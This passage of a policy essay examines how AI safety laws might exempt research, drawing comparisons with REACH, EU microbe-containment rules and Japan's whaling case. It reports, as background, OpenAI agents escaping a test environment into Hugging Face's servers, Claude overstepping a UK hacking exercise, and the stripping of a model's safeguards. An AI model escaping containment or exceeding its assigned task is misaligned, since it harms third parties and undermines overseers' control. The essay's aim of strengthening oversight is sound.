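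Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend these testers' accounts, and would offer an appeal when it did. Testers would have to avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. The exemption is therefore conditional on how testers behave, not on where they work. Longpre and colleagues considered it essential that the company not be the only judge of good faith.

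Companies have moved slowly since then. OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) presented the idea to American policymakers, and more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting it. But in February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection.

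In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report security flaws, published a standard promise for AI companies to adopt. Its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* goes beyond traditional security flaws to cover the investigation of any "unintended outcome". But it is voluntary, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. Anthropic's own programme for reporting security flaws excludes ways of getting round a model's safeguards, which people can report by email instead. Anthropic also reserves "final and sole discretion" over who is acting in good faith, the kind of clause that Longpre and colleagues had criticised, though it promises to presume good faith if testers follow its rules.

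American law gives outside testers little protection. The Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking statute, but the policy gives researchers no enforceable rights and may not cover all AI research. The US Copyright Office declined to create an exemption for AI testing, although it indicated that some common techniques may already be lawful, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The disclose.io review found no safe harbour for security research in any of the ten state AI bills it examined. Connecticut's came closest because it defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access, which excludes tests approved by the system's owner.

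The review also describes how safeguards can get in the way of legitimate work. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the July break-in, they first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests, so they had to use an open-weight model on their own computers. Those safeguards existed before most of the state laws. The review predicts that the laws will make companies stricter, but acknowledges that this is only an inference.

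The EU has gone furthest in protecting independent evaluators. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who meet its conditions, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. However, this part of the Code covers models already on the market, so it would not have helped anyone examine the prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

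These safe harbours are a good idea, but they are not a reason to exempt developers from safety duties. They increase scrutiny by stopping a company from punishing people who examine its models, while an exemption for the company's own research would usually reduce scrutiny. A legislature could easily create a safe harbour without creating that exemption.

### Safety work that also makes models more capable

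An exemption for safety research requires distinguishing it from capability work, which is often difficult. *Safetywashing* (2024) argues that many tests of AI safety largely track general capability. For example, a more capable model may answer questions more truthfully without anyone having worked on honesty, and the same improvement could make it more useful for building weapons. The paper warns that companies can present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, and recommends tests on which greater capability alone does not raise a model's score.

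Suppose a company trains a model to find flaws in software so that engineers can fix them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives this as an example of an ability that helps both attackers and defenders. If the company intends only defence, it would qualify for the exemption under a purpose test. But a thief who copied the weights would get the same model whatever the company intended.

The label "safety research" is also a poor guide to how dangerous an experiment is. Anthropic's code-writing experiment and OpenAI's ExploitGym test both qualify, but only the OpenAI test ended with agents inside another company's servers. A blanket exemption for safety research would remove outside scrutiny from the most dangerous tests as well as the harmless ones.

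### Rules that go out of date

There is good evidence that early rules can go out of date. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter warned that the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations may have been right when the Act passed, but might soon fail to single out the most advanced models. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. Duties meant for a handful of companies could then apply to much smaller developers, perhaps including some academic groups.

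This is a better argument for updating the threshold than for exempting research. The drafters pointed out that the Commission can already raise the threshold. EU legislators also postponed the Act's high-risk duties in July 2026, so its rules are easier to change than "lock in" implies. A duty to log what an AI agent does or to protect a model's weights should also stay useful longer than a numerical threshold, because it doesn't depend on predicting how much computation a dangerous model will need.

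Waiting to regulate research also has risks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that rapid progress could push governments into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. A government seems more likely to make that mistake after a serious accident if an exemption has kept it from learning anything about in-house research.

Evidence that duties drive research away is weaker. Wernick and Meding put the chance that the AI Act will affect researchers at more than 50 per cent, citing the EU's privacy law, which caused serious difficulties for biomedical research. The comparison is reasonable for cost and delay, but it does not show that scientists moved abroad. Critics of Madey made the same prediction, and later surveys found little disruption.

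A company that wants to sell a model in the EU has to comply with the Act wherever it does its research, so it gains little by moving its laboratory. But it might keep an in-house model outside the Act simply by denying its European staff access. The threat to relocate is therefore most credible for in-house models, the work a safety regulator would most want to see. An agreement between governments would do more to counter that threat than an exemption granted by one of them.

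### Academic freedom and free speech

In the United States, a government that tried to stop AI researchers from publishing would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider requiring companies to get official approval before training or releasing a powerful model, and allowing the government to classify AI research, much as it classifies research on nuclear weapons. They think both policies are sound, which makes their doubts about the legality of the second more persuasive.

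Courts are especially hostile to bans imposed before publication. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying research would be presumptively unconstitutional, and that the government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. They expect courts to accept approval rules for models if Congress authorises them and companies have a fair way to contest decisions.

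They also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. One of their main precedents is Bernstein v. Department of State, in which the government required a researcher to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal trial court ruled in 1996 that this requirement restricted speech. On appeal, the judges distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, and weights look more like the second kind. The case never reached the Supreme Court and does not bind other courts, so the question is still open.

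Free speech is therefore a strong reason to exempt scientific papers, but a weak reason to exempt a company from protecting its weights or monitoring its tests. But a paper describing a much more efficient way to train models could spread faster than any stolen weights, and it would have the strongest legal protection.

European law also protects scientific freedom as a fundamental right. Wernick and Meding accept that this freedom should give way when research threatens health, safety or other fundamental rights. They object that the AI Act gives scientists duties designed for manufacturers instead of safeguards that suit research.

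### Telling a regulator in private

Developers have good reasons to keep unreleased work secret, since publishing it could help attackers or let a competitor copy a new training method. But a company can tell a regulator about a model without telling anyone else. Signatories to the Code of Practice, for example, already give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework, which the Act's confidentiality rules protect.

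Early notice can also help people defend themselves. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes an early warning system in which developers would report capabilities that can be used for both good and harm. For instance, if a company found that its unreleased model could break into hospital software, officials could alert the people who maintain that software before anyone else had a similar model. A public announcement would also alert attackers.

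Regulators can leak or be hacked, which is a reason to keep reports short, restrict who reads them, and leave out model weights and the most sensitive methods. Companies may also worry that a report will be used as evidence against them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes rules that reduce penalties for organisations that find a violation through regular audits, disclose it promptly and fix it, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

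A drawback of private reporting is that outsiders cannot check whether the regulator understood the report or acted on it. An exemption from reporting would leave the regulator uninformed as well.

### Large-scale work inside companies

Suppose a company spends a year training stronger and stronger models in-house to automate its own research. It can afford to comply. Some of its work is safety research, but training a more capable model isn't safety research just because the company will test the model afterwards. Its scientists' papers may be protected speech, and its trade secrets are a reason to keep its reports confidential. None of this is a good reason to exempt the company from securing its weights, monitoring its agents or telling a regulator what it is doing.

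The company's best argument is that needing an official's permission for every experiment would delay safety tests along with everything else, and researchers might run fewer of them. Duties that a company can carry out while the work continues, such as monitoring, are easier to justify. Even these can slow research, as OpenAI said of its own new safeguards, but OpenAI still asked California to require monitoring.

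A small team can also do dangerous work. It could download a strong open-weight model, train it to stop refusing requests, and make it better at hacking for a tiny fraction of what the original model cost. Like the student who studied job applications, the team may be unable to afford a compliance department. A law based only on revenue and training cost would exempt both.

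## Exemptions in laws against physical harm and the limits of the comparison

Like patent and copyright law, laws on chemicals, genetically modified microbes and whaling make allowances for research, but they are a closer match to AI safety rules because they exist to prevent physical harm. Judges in the patent and copyright cases never had to ask how dangerous an experiment was, so those cases don't help to separate a student's study of hiring software from a small team's hacking model.

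### When the public bears the risk

If a patent exemption is too wide, the patent owner loses money. The owner knows what it owns, often watches its competitors, and can sue. A court can usually order compensation for the loss, as when a jury awarded Amgen $70 million for Hospira's extra batches. Even so, owners rarely noticed when academics used their patents.

If an exemption in an AI safety law is too wide, almost anyone could be hurt. Suppose a company keeps an unreleased model on badly protected servers and a thief copies it. The people the thief later attacks had no way of knowing the model existed, so they could not have complained about the security. Hugging Face noticed its intruder and might recover its costs, but money cannot reverse a death. The largest harms these laws address could also cost more than the developer is worth.

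Of all the parts of patent and copyright law, private lawsuits after the fact therefore carry over worst. They still have some value, because fear of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful. A state can also sue on the public's behalf, as California has done. But a company has less to fear when its work is secret and the harm is hard to trace.

Other lessons do apply to AI, because they come from how organisations work and how lawyers argue. Research usually has several purposes, as it did at Duke. One organisation can do exempt work that another turns into a product, as happened with LAION's dataset. Courts can also broaden vague terms, as American courts did when they extended "reasonably related" from generic drugs to heart valves.

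Drift could be worse in a safety law. In the patent cases, a patent owner always argued for the narrow reading, and sometimes won. If a regulator lets a developer stretch a safety exemption, nobody else may have the right to challenge it in court. Most of the arguments about the wording would then come from companies that want a broader reading.

### Research under the EU's chemicals law

REACH is the EU's main regulation on chemicals. Companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year normally have to register it with the European Chemicals Agency. REACH also restricts some hazardous substances and requires authorisation to use others. The agency's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development (SR&D)* (2017) explains how these rules apply to research.

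Under REACH, scientific research covers experiments and analysis on less than a tonne of a substance a year "under controlled conditions". This means limiting the exposure of people and the environment, for example by letting only qualified staff handle the substance and by collecting the waste. Nobody has to register less than a tonne anyway, so the exemption matters mainly because it lifts the restrictions and the need for authorisation. A chemist can therefore study a small amount of a substance that is banned from ordinary use.

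Product-oriented research includes, for example, testing a new production process in a pilot plant. A company can use a tonne or more of a substance for such research without registering it, but has to notify the agency first and can normally start two weeks later. The exemption lasts five years. The agency can extend it by up to five more years, or up to ten for medicines and for substances that the company does not put on the market.

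Only the company and customers it has listed may work with the substance, which must never reach the general public. The company must collect any left over at the end. The agency can impose conditions. The restrictions also still apply unless they specifically exempt this kind of research. Researchers therefore get less freedom as the quantity grows.

REACH also provides for mixed purposes and transfers. In one of the agency's examples, a company makes 11 tonnes of a substance and uses two for product-oriented research. It notifies the agency about those two and registers on the basis of the other nine, so the 11 tonnes don't have to be assigned a single purpose. A university that sends a hazardous sample to another institute must label it and supply safety information. An AI developer could also pass on safety information with a model's weights, but it could not divide one model into a research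 part and a commercial part.

### Pistillo's use of REACH

Pistillo uses REACH to interpret "scientific" research in the AI Act as small, controlled work that isn't aimed at a product. This interpretation fits the recital that contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research. Pistillo also suggests that lawmakers may be more lenient towards scientific research because controlled conditions would limit the damage from an accident.

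REACH supports only part of this reading. According to the European Chemicals Agency, product-oriented work on less than a tonne a year also counts as scientific research, so a chemist who uses 200 kilograms of pigment to develop a commercial paint can qualify for the exemption if the conditions are controlled. REACH separates the two kinds of research mainly by quantity.

If a court applied that approach to the AI Act, a company could claim the scientific exemption for a small model used to develop a product. This would contradict the recital, so the purpose part of Pistillo's test has to be based on the Act itself. The part about controlled conditions is more useful for safety because it depends on whether an experiment could hurt anyone outside the laboratory.

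### What could replace the tonne

A threshold in tonnes works for REACH because more of a given substance usually means more exposure. An AI law modelled on REACH would need its own measure, and the obvious candidate is the computing power used to train a model, which developers can estimate before they start and which the EU and California already use. But training computation is only a rough guide to how capable a model might be, and it doesn't measure how many copies are running or what they can access. OpenAI's prototype would have had the same training computation if it had run as a single copy on a computer with no network connection.

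It is also unclear whose computation to count. A small team that downloads a strong model and removes its safeguards uses very little computation of its own. If a law also counted the computation that went into the original model, it would cover the team, but also every student who experiments on the same model.

REACH applies its one-tonne limit to each legal entity, however many laboratories it has. This appears to let a group with three subsidiaries claim the allowance three times. An AI law would have to count the computation used by related companies together, or a developer could split a large project among them.

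Counting the copies in use, or listing what they have permission to do, would come closer to measuring exposure, but these can change from hour to hour, and a company might cross a threshold based on them without noticing. Computation is better as a first filter for excluding most student projects than as a measure of danger.

### Microbes in the laboratory

The EU's rules on genetically modified micro-organisms have no general research exemption. *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) covers "contained use", which includes modifying, growing, storing and destroying these organisms behind safety barriers. It exempts some types of organism, but only if they meet set safety criteria. The same rules apply whether the scientists work for a university or hope to sell the result.

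The laboratory first assesses the risk of the work and assigns it to one of four classes. Each class has its own level of containment, and the laboratory must involve the authorities more as the risk rises.

| Class | Risk | What the laboratory must do before starting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Notify the authority when it first uses the premises for contained use, then keep a record of each assessment |
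| 2 | Low | Notify the authority, and wait up to 45 days if the premises are new to work of this class |
| 3 | Moderate | Notify the authority and wait for written consent, due within 45 or 90 days |
| 4 | High | The same as for class 3, with stricter containment |

The authority checks the laboratory's assessment and can ask for changes, limit how long the work may continue, or stop it. If the class is unclear, the laboratory must take the stricter precautions unless the authority agrees that there is enough evidence for lighter ones. An annex to the European Union directive also requires the laboratory to consider the scale of the work and any unusual procedures, such as infecting animals or using equipment that produces aerosols, so the same microbe can be in a higher class in one experiment than in another.

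If a containment failure could seriously endanger people outside, there must be an emergency plan before work begins. Laboratories must report accidents immediately, including any significant unintended release that "could" present a hazard. EU governments must analyse each accident, and the European Commission keeps a register of causes and lessons. But California's AI law requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. A reporting rule like the one for microbes would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in as soon as it knew about it.

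The directive's treatment of secrecy is a good model for AI. A laboratory can ask the authority to keep commercially sensitive details confidential, but not its name and location, the class of the work, the containment measures or the foreseeable harm. Under a similar rule, an AI company could keep its training methods secret, but the public would know that it was doing high-risk work and roughly what precautions it was taking. Some details of those precautions might have to stay secret because they could help an attacker.

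An AI model is harder to contain than a microbe in one respect, because it can look for weaknesses in its containment. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that the company had meant to be closed. A 90-day wait is also long for a developer that may train several versions of a model in that time. The directive is still the closest of these laws to what is needed for AI, because its duties begin before anyone sells anything and it requires very little paperwork for a small, safe experiment.

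### Japan's research whaling

Risk classes leave open whether a large programme is really research. In a case Australia brought in 2010, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Japan's whaling was. The International Whaling Commission had voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. Under the whaling convention, each government issues research permits to its own nationals. The Commission's scientists review the plans beforehand, but the government decides.

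Japan killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years under its first programme. It started the second, JARPA II, in 2005, before the Commission's scientists had finished their final review of the first. The new plan roughly doubled the yearly target for minke whales, to 850, and added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

The actual catches were mostly much smaller. Records from the International Whaling Commission show that Japan took 856 minke whales in the first season, between 507 and 680 in each of the next four, and only 103 in 2012–13. It killed 18 fin whales in the first seven seasons and no humpbacks. Yet Japan left its aims and targets unchanged and said it could still get meaningful results from the smaller catches. The Court took this as a sign that the targets were higher than the research required.

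Australia had asked the judges to adopt a four-part definition of scientific research, including peer review and achievable aims. They declined to define it at all and asked only whether the programme was reasonable for its stated aims. Those aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed, so Japan could not kill extra whales to fund the research by selling their meat. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not justify giving an experimental model to its whole staff by saying that their work helped to fund the experiment.

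This test relied on Japan's own research plan, which set out targets and methods. The Court found by thirteen votes to three that Japan had met its duty to submit the plan. Without the plan, the judges would have had little to compare the catches with. The same test would be hard to apply to an AI company that never had to write down an experiment's purpose, size or end date.

### What followed the judgment

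The Court ordered Japan to revoke its permits for JARPA II and issue no more for that programme. It saw no need for a wider order, because it expected Japan to take account of the judgment when considering future permits. Japan cancelled the next Antarctic hunt but planned to return. The South China Morning Post's *Japan to start new 'research whaling' in Antarctic, despite IWC resolution* reports that a government spokesman announced preparations for new research whaling a day after the Commission called for tougher procedures in a non-binding resolution.

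The new programme was called NEWREP-A. Japan's government responded to the Court's criticisms point by point in the Fisheries Agency's *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)*. The programme would last twelve years, with a review after six. Japan had examined non-lethal methods, given reasons for its sample size, and planned for seasons when it caught too few whales. In 2015 a panel of the Commission's experts found that the proposal still did not demonstrate a need to kill whales. Japan went ahead with a yearly target of 333.

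The new quota was much lower than the old target, but Japan then killed between 333 and 335 minke whales in each of four seasons, according to the International Whaling Commission. That was more than in any of JARPA II's last four seasons. National Geographic (2016) reports that a whale conservation group thought the lower quota made little practical difference.

The Institute of Cetacean Research, the Japanese foundation that received the permits for JARPA II, describes NEWREP-A's main aim as preparing for sustainable commercial whaling of Antarctic minke whales. Under REACH, that would count as product-oriented research. The whaling convention has no separate category for such research, so Japan did not have to hide the aim. The catches alone can't show whether Japan sincerely tried to follow the judgment or learned how to write a plan that would survive another one.

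Japan left the Commission in 2019. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that Japan would stop taking whales in the Antarctic and resume commercial whaling in its own waters. Since then Japan has surveyed Antarctic whales without killing them, according to the ministry's *Japan's Whaling is Sustainably conducted*. Some useful research was evidently possible without killing whales, although the Court had accepted that researchers could get certain data only from dead ones. The ban on commercial whaling still stands for the Commission's members. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026) reports that supporters of whaling failed to reopen the question at a meeting that ended in October.

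The Court's test worked well for identifying a programme whose scale did not match its aims, but the ruling came more than eight years after JARPA II began, when the whales had already been killed. Nobody with the power to reject the original plan or its replacement reviewed either one before it began. An AI regulator using the same test would need to apply it before the most dangerous work began, and again whenever a developer submitted a revised plan.

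### Whether AI hazards are too hard to measure

A critic could fairly ask whether any of these laws can guide AI rules. Inspectors can weigh a chemical, identify a microbe and count whales, but they have no agreed unit for measuring how dangerous an AI model is.

None of these criteria measures danger directly. A kilogram of one substance can do more harm than a tonne of another, but REACH uses weight because it is easy to check. Laboratories use judgement to classify work with microbes, and the authority can disagree. In the case against Japan over whaling, the whales were easy to count, and the dispute was about whether the numbers made sense.

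A regulator could also learn a lot about an AI experiment from facts that are fairly easy to check, such as whether the model can reach the internet, whether anyone monitors it, whether the developer has reduced its safeguards, and who can copy the weights. In its July test, OpenAI gave one of its strongest models a hacking task, with reduced safeguards and no live monitoring of the model's reasoning. A regulator could have classed the test as high-risk without knowing exactly how well the prototype could hack.

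The objection has more force for new models. A microbiologist usually modifies an organism whose main hazards are already known. An AI developer may not find out what a model can do until after training it, and further training or new tools can change its abilities. If an AI law copied the rule that doubtful cases get the stricter treatment, nearly every experiment on a frontier model could end up in the highest class, including the safety tests that people most want developers to run promptly. The rule is easier to accept if stricter treatment means stronger containment and closer monitoring, which a developer can set up straight away, than if it means waiting 90 days for consent.

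## Ways to draw an exemption, tested on the same cases

An AI law can require containment or monitoring only for experiments that it covers, so its drafters have to decide which research to exempt. The easiest way to compare the possible definitions is to apply each one to the same six cases:

1. **Student.** A doctoral student trains a small model to deceive its users, on one university computer, to find out whether a detector notices.
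2. **Evaluator.** A small testing company checks whether a released model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer has switched off the model's safeguards for the test.
3. **Prototype.** A frontier developer gives an unreleased model hacking tasks and uses it for nothing else.
4. **Coding agent.** Staff at a frontier developer use an unreleased model every day to write the training code for its successor.
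5. **Handover.** A non-profit institute spends $400 million training a frontier model and then gives the weights to a company.
6. **Year in testing.** A frontier developer keeps its best model "in testing" for a year. Meanwhile its lawyers and accountants use the model for ordinary work and occasionally fill in a feedback form.

A good rule would leave the student alone and let the evaluator work without much delay. In the other four cases, somebody outside the organisation should be able to find out what it is doing.

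The table applies seven definitions in their simplest form. "Exempt" means the people doing the work have no safety duties, and "disputed" means both sides would have a reasonable argument.

| What the law exempts | Student | Evaluator | Prototype | Coding agent | Handover | Year in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: work done solely for research | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
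| Beneficiary: universities and non-profit bodies | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Stage: anything not offered to the public | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Stage and effect: systems not yet available for use, unless testing could harm people's rights | Exempt | Covered | Disputed | Disputed | Exempt until handover | Disputed |
| Scale: training a model with less than 10²⁶ operations | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
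| Function: systems without important work, sensitive access or reduced safeguards | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Covered | Disputed | Covered |
| Company: developers spending under $1 billion a year on AI research | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Covered |

Drawing the exemption by scale gives the right answer in all six cases, partly because the four that need scrutiny all happen to involve a frontier model. The same rule would exempt a small team that removed the safeguards from a downloaded model.

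### Purpose and beneficiary tests

The feedback forms show how easily a company can game a purpose test, because they make the lawyers' ordinary work look like research. The word "solely" should prevent this, but only if a regulator can find out what the lawyers were doing. The regulator could compare a written research plan with records of who used the model, much as the judges compared Japan's whaling plan with its catches.

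The prototype would stay exempt however carefully its purpose was checked, because its only purpose really is research. A strict purpose test would also burden honest scientists in companies, who would have to show that their work has no commercial purpose.

A beneficiary test is much easier to check, since a regulator can look up whether a body is a university or a charity. But it gives the wrong result in both cases, exempting the institute with the $400 million model and subjecting the small testing company to the rules. A ban on companies having decisive influence over a research body, as in EU copyright law, would not necessarily help, because the institute may be completely independent and simply want the company to have the model.

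### Stage tests in China and the Council of Europe

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI use a simple stage test. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the public.

Because the article mentions use as well as research, the coding agent and the model "in testing" are exempt without anyone having to call the work research. This is deliberate policy, and it suits rules that are mostly about the content the public sees. It burdens almost no research, and a regulator can easily check whether the public can use a service. A company could try to stretch the exemption by selling only to selected businesses and arguing that they are not the public. But for a law about stolen weights or escaped agents, a test based on public use applies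 too late, even if no company tries to stretch it.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, which binds the states that join it, bases its research exemption partly on potential effects. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activity has the "potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law".

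The word "potential" is useful because it lets the limit apply before anyone is hurt. OpenAI could still have argued in July that its hacking test had no such potential, since the test environment was meant to be closed. A regulator could have replied that closed environments fail and that nobody was monitoring this one. A law that borrowed the wording would need to require a written assessment before the test and let the regulator disagree with it. Otherwise a developer could get around the limit by making an optimistic guess and not sharing it.

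The convention's wording also has two gaps. It mentions testing, so it may not apply to a company that leaves the weights of a half-trained model badly protected. It also exempts only work on systems that are not yet available, which leaves out the evaluator, who works on a released model. Read literally, an AI law with this exemption would put more duties on an outsider checking a product than it would have put on the company developing it a month earlier.

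### Counting computation

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* makes the standard case for a threshold based on training computation, which is that computation is fairly easy to define, measure and verify, and that the threshold automatically spares smaller developers. A regulator could check a company's figures against its cloud bills or the number of chips in its data centres.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think the definition is harder than it looks. Developers now use models to write training data for other models, and it is unclear whether the computation used to write that data should count. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so developers may repeat the same stretch of training. A company near the threshold has a reason to count computation in whatever way keeps it below.

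Small models can also be very capable. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 1047. It belonged to a new type of model that improves when it uses more computation while answering, and a training threshold does not count that computation.

Suppose the coding agent discovers a much more efficient design, and the company uses that design to train a stronger successor with a tenth of the computation. The rule would then cover the agent but exempt its successor. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two questions that a court would struggle to answer: whether the successor should inherit the older model's status, and whether it matters how much human researchers contributed to the discovery.

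Kwon and Casper also mention a cap on the total computation a company can use to run a model before it has to comply. This would help with the model "in testing", because a few researchers trying it out would stay under the cap, while a whole company using it for a year would soon exceed it. The cap would also limit how long an insecure model could stay in heavy use. A company might avoid the cap by restarting the count with a slightly altered copy, so the law would have to count the computation used by related versions together. The cap would also burden some safety research, because finding a rare fault can mean running a model millions of times.

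### What a system does and can reach

Kwon and Casper also describe triggers based on function, under which duties could begin when an organisation relies on a system for consequential work, when the system can access sensitive infrastructure, or when it runs with reduced safeguards. They present this as an option with drawbacks and do not endorse it.

This is the most direct way to deal with the coding agent. The company depends on the code, so it doesn't matter whether the engineers call their work research. The lawyers' and accountants' work counts for the same reason.

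The part about safeguards is too broad on its own. Evaluators have to reduce a model's safeguards to do their job, so they would take on the full duties. The student's model might also count, if a model that never had safeguards is treated like one that has lost them. A better version would require a second condition besides reduced safeguards, such as internet access or a model above a size threshold.

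Kwon and Casper see verification as the main weakness, since a regulator would depend on what the company says about its own systems. A company could spread a job over five models and say that it relies on none of them, or have an employee approve each piece of code in a few seconds and say that a human made the decision. Access is easier to check than reliance because the company's systems record the permissions it has given a model, and an inspector can ask to see them.

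Ball and Ramakrishnan object to starting the duties when tests find that a model has a dangerous ability, because a developer could then avoid the duties by not testing. The public depends heavily on companies to investigate their own models, so a law that punished them for finding dangerous abilities would do real damage.

### Duties on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large developers rather than to particular models. Their illustrative wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, which the law supervises as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

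Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A company might fail to vet new staff or lose a secret training method to a foreign government. It might own a capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the risk might arise only when somebody connects the two.

For the prototype, the coding agent and the year in testing, this approach removes the argument about labels, because the company has duties whatever it calls the work. Checking spending against audited accounts is also much easier for a regulator than inspecting training runs. The obvious ways to game the rule are to move costs out of the research budget or to split the work between subsidiaries. Chinese firms moved costs into their research budgets to get a tax cut. Ball and Ramakrishnan would account for closely related groups of companies.

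Their definition of the spending has a less obvious weakness. It counts only work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of making a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks. This brings back a purpose test, because a company could argue that a billion dollars spent on a specialised hacking model did not count.

The burden falls on harmless research inside large companies. A laboratory that studies how networks learn would be covered because a large company owns it, while a university group doing identical experiments would not. This matters less if the duties are company-wide, such as vetting staff and protecting weights, because those don't require paperwork for each experiment.

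The $400 million institute is a more serious problem, because it never reaches the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a mixed version in which training one large model triggers duties for everything the organisation does. That would cover the institute and also the coding agent's more efficient successor, since the agent would already have triggered duties for the company. The mixed version seems better than either pure version, though counting the computation for the first model would still be difficult.

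Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after co-writing the paper, and now works at OpenAI, according to Singer and colleagues. The proposal would place duties on OpenAI, so it is not obviously self-serving, although large companies can usually afford such duties.

### Containment and authorised testers

All seven definitions decide in advance whether work is exempt. A lawmaker can also exempt it only while the researcher meets certain conditions.

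American copyright law, for example, generally forbids people to break the digital locks on software, but since 2015 an exemption has let them do so for good-faith security research. They need a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the computer's owner. They must work in "an environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", and must use what they learn mainly to make such devices or their users safer. The exemption covers independent researchers as well as those who work for universities or companies.

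A student with one offline computer could meet a similar condition for AI in an afternoon, and an evaluator could meet it with a bit more work. The word "designed" is a problem, because OpenAI had designed its July test environment to be closed and so might have kept the exemption even while its agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. An AI law would do better to name the measures it requires, such as live monitoring and a way to stop the test, and to end the exemption when a researcher knows that containment has failed.

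A company could still abuse this exemption by describing containment that it mostly hasn't put in place. To check, an inspector could examine the network settings and logs, or have an independent team try to break out of the environment before the company puts a strong model in it. Requiring containment would hinder some useful research, because certain abilities appear only when a model can use the real internet. Those experiments could go ahead under closer supervision.

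Making or possessing sexual images of children is a crime in the UK, so a developer that checks whether its image generator can produce them risks committing that crime. In November 2025 the government proposed a change to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests under safeguards.

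Authorisation makes sense when the test itself produces something that almost nobody should have. That could include testing whether a model can design a dangerous virus. Compliance is relatively easy to check because the regulator knows who the testers are and can inspect them or withdraw permission.

Official authorisation would be a poor condition for most AI research. The student would have to apply to a ministry before training a small model. A government could refuse testers who had embarrassed it, and a company could favour whichever authorised tester was least demanding. Official status also doesn't make a test safe, as the UK AI Security Institute found when Claude went beyond its hacking exercise.

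### Notice, time limits and transfers

A notice to a regulator can be short. For a large experiment, it might state the model's size, what the developer wants to find out, what the model can access, who is monitoring it and when the work will end. The developer would not need the regulator's approval. If the experiment later became a business tool, the regulator could at least compare the tool with the notice.

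The developer of the prototype could file such a notice in an hour. Developers could try to get around the requirement with a vague notice, such as "general capability research, twelve months". A regulator could reject notices that lack a specific question or end date, and check the others against data centre records or staff reports. For the student, even an hour of paperwork before each experiment would be a nuisance with no benefit, so the requirement should apply only above some threshold of size or risk.

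A time limit is the simplest way to deal with the company that keeps its best model "in testing" for a year. If the exemption lasts sixty days from the first in-house use, the company has to comply on day sixty-one whether or not it has finished testing. The EU's chemicals law allows five years, but a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

The company might retrain the model slightly, give it a new name and claim another sixty days. To prevent this, the clock should run from the first version in a family of models, at least until the developer trains a new model from scratch. The limit should not apply to old or small models, which researchers may have good reason to study for years.

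Legislators can also put a time limit on the exemption itself. The American exemption for security research lapses after three years unless officials renew it, which they have done each time so far. This forces a regular review, which a technology that changes as fast as AI probably needs. But researchers can't plan a long project if they don't know whether it will stay legal, so if the exemption lapses, projects already under way should get time to finish.

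In the handover case, duties could resume when the company receives the model, much as in the early version of New York's law. Licences and private access over the internet should also count as transfers. Otherwise the institute could keep the weights on its own computers and let the company use them remotely.

Even then, the company might never touch the model. It could ask the institute to generate millions of answers with the model and then train a smaller one on them, or it could hire the institute's staff. A regulator could find some of these arrangements by asking for contracts and funding agreements. Institutes that share models with many partners would have to keep a record of who received what. That burden seems reasonable for a $400 million model, but not for the student's model.

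Revived duties also do nothing about theft before the transfer.

### Lifting some duties and keeping others

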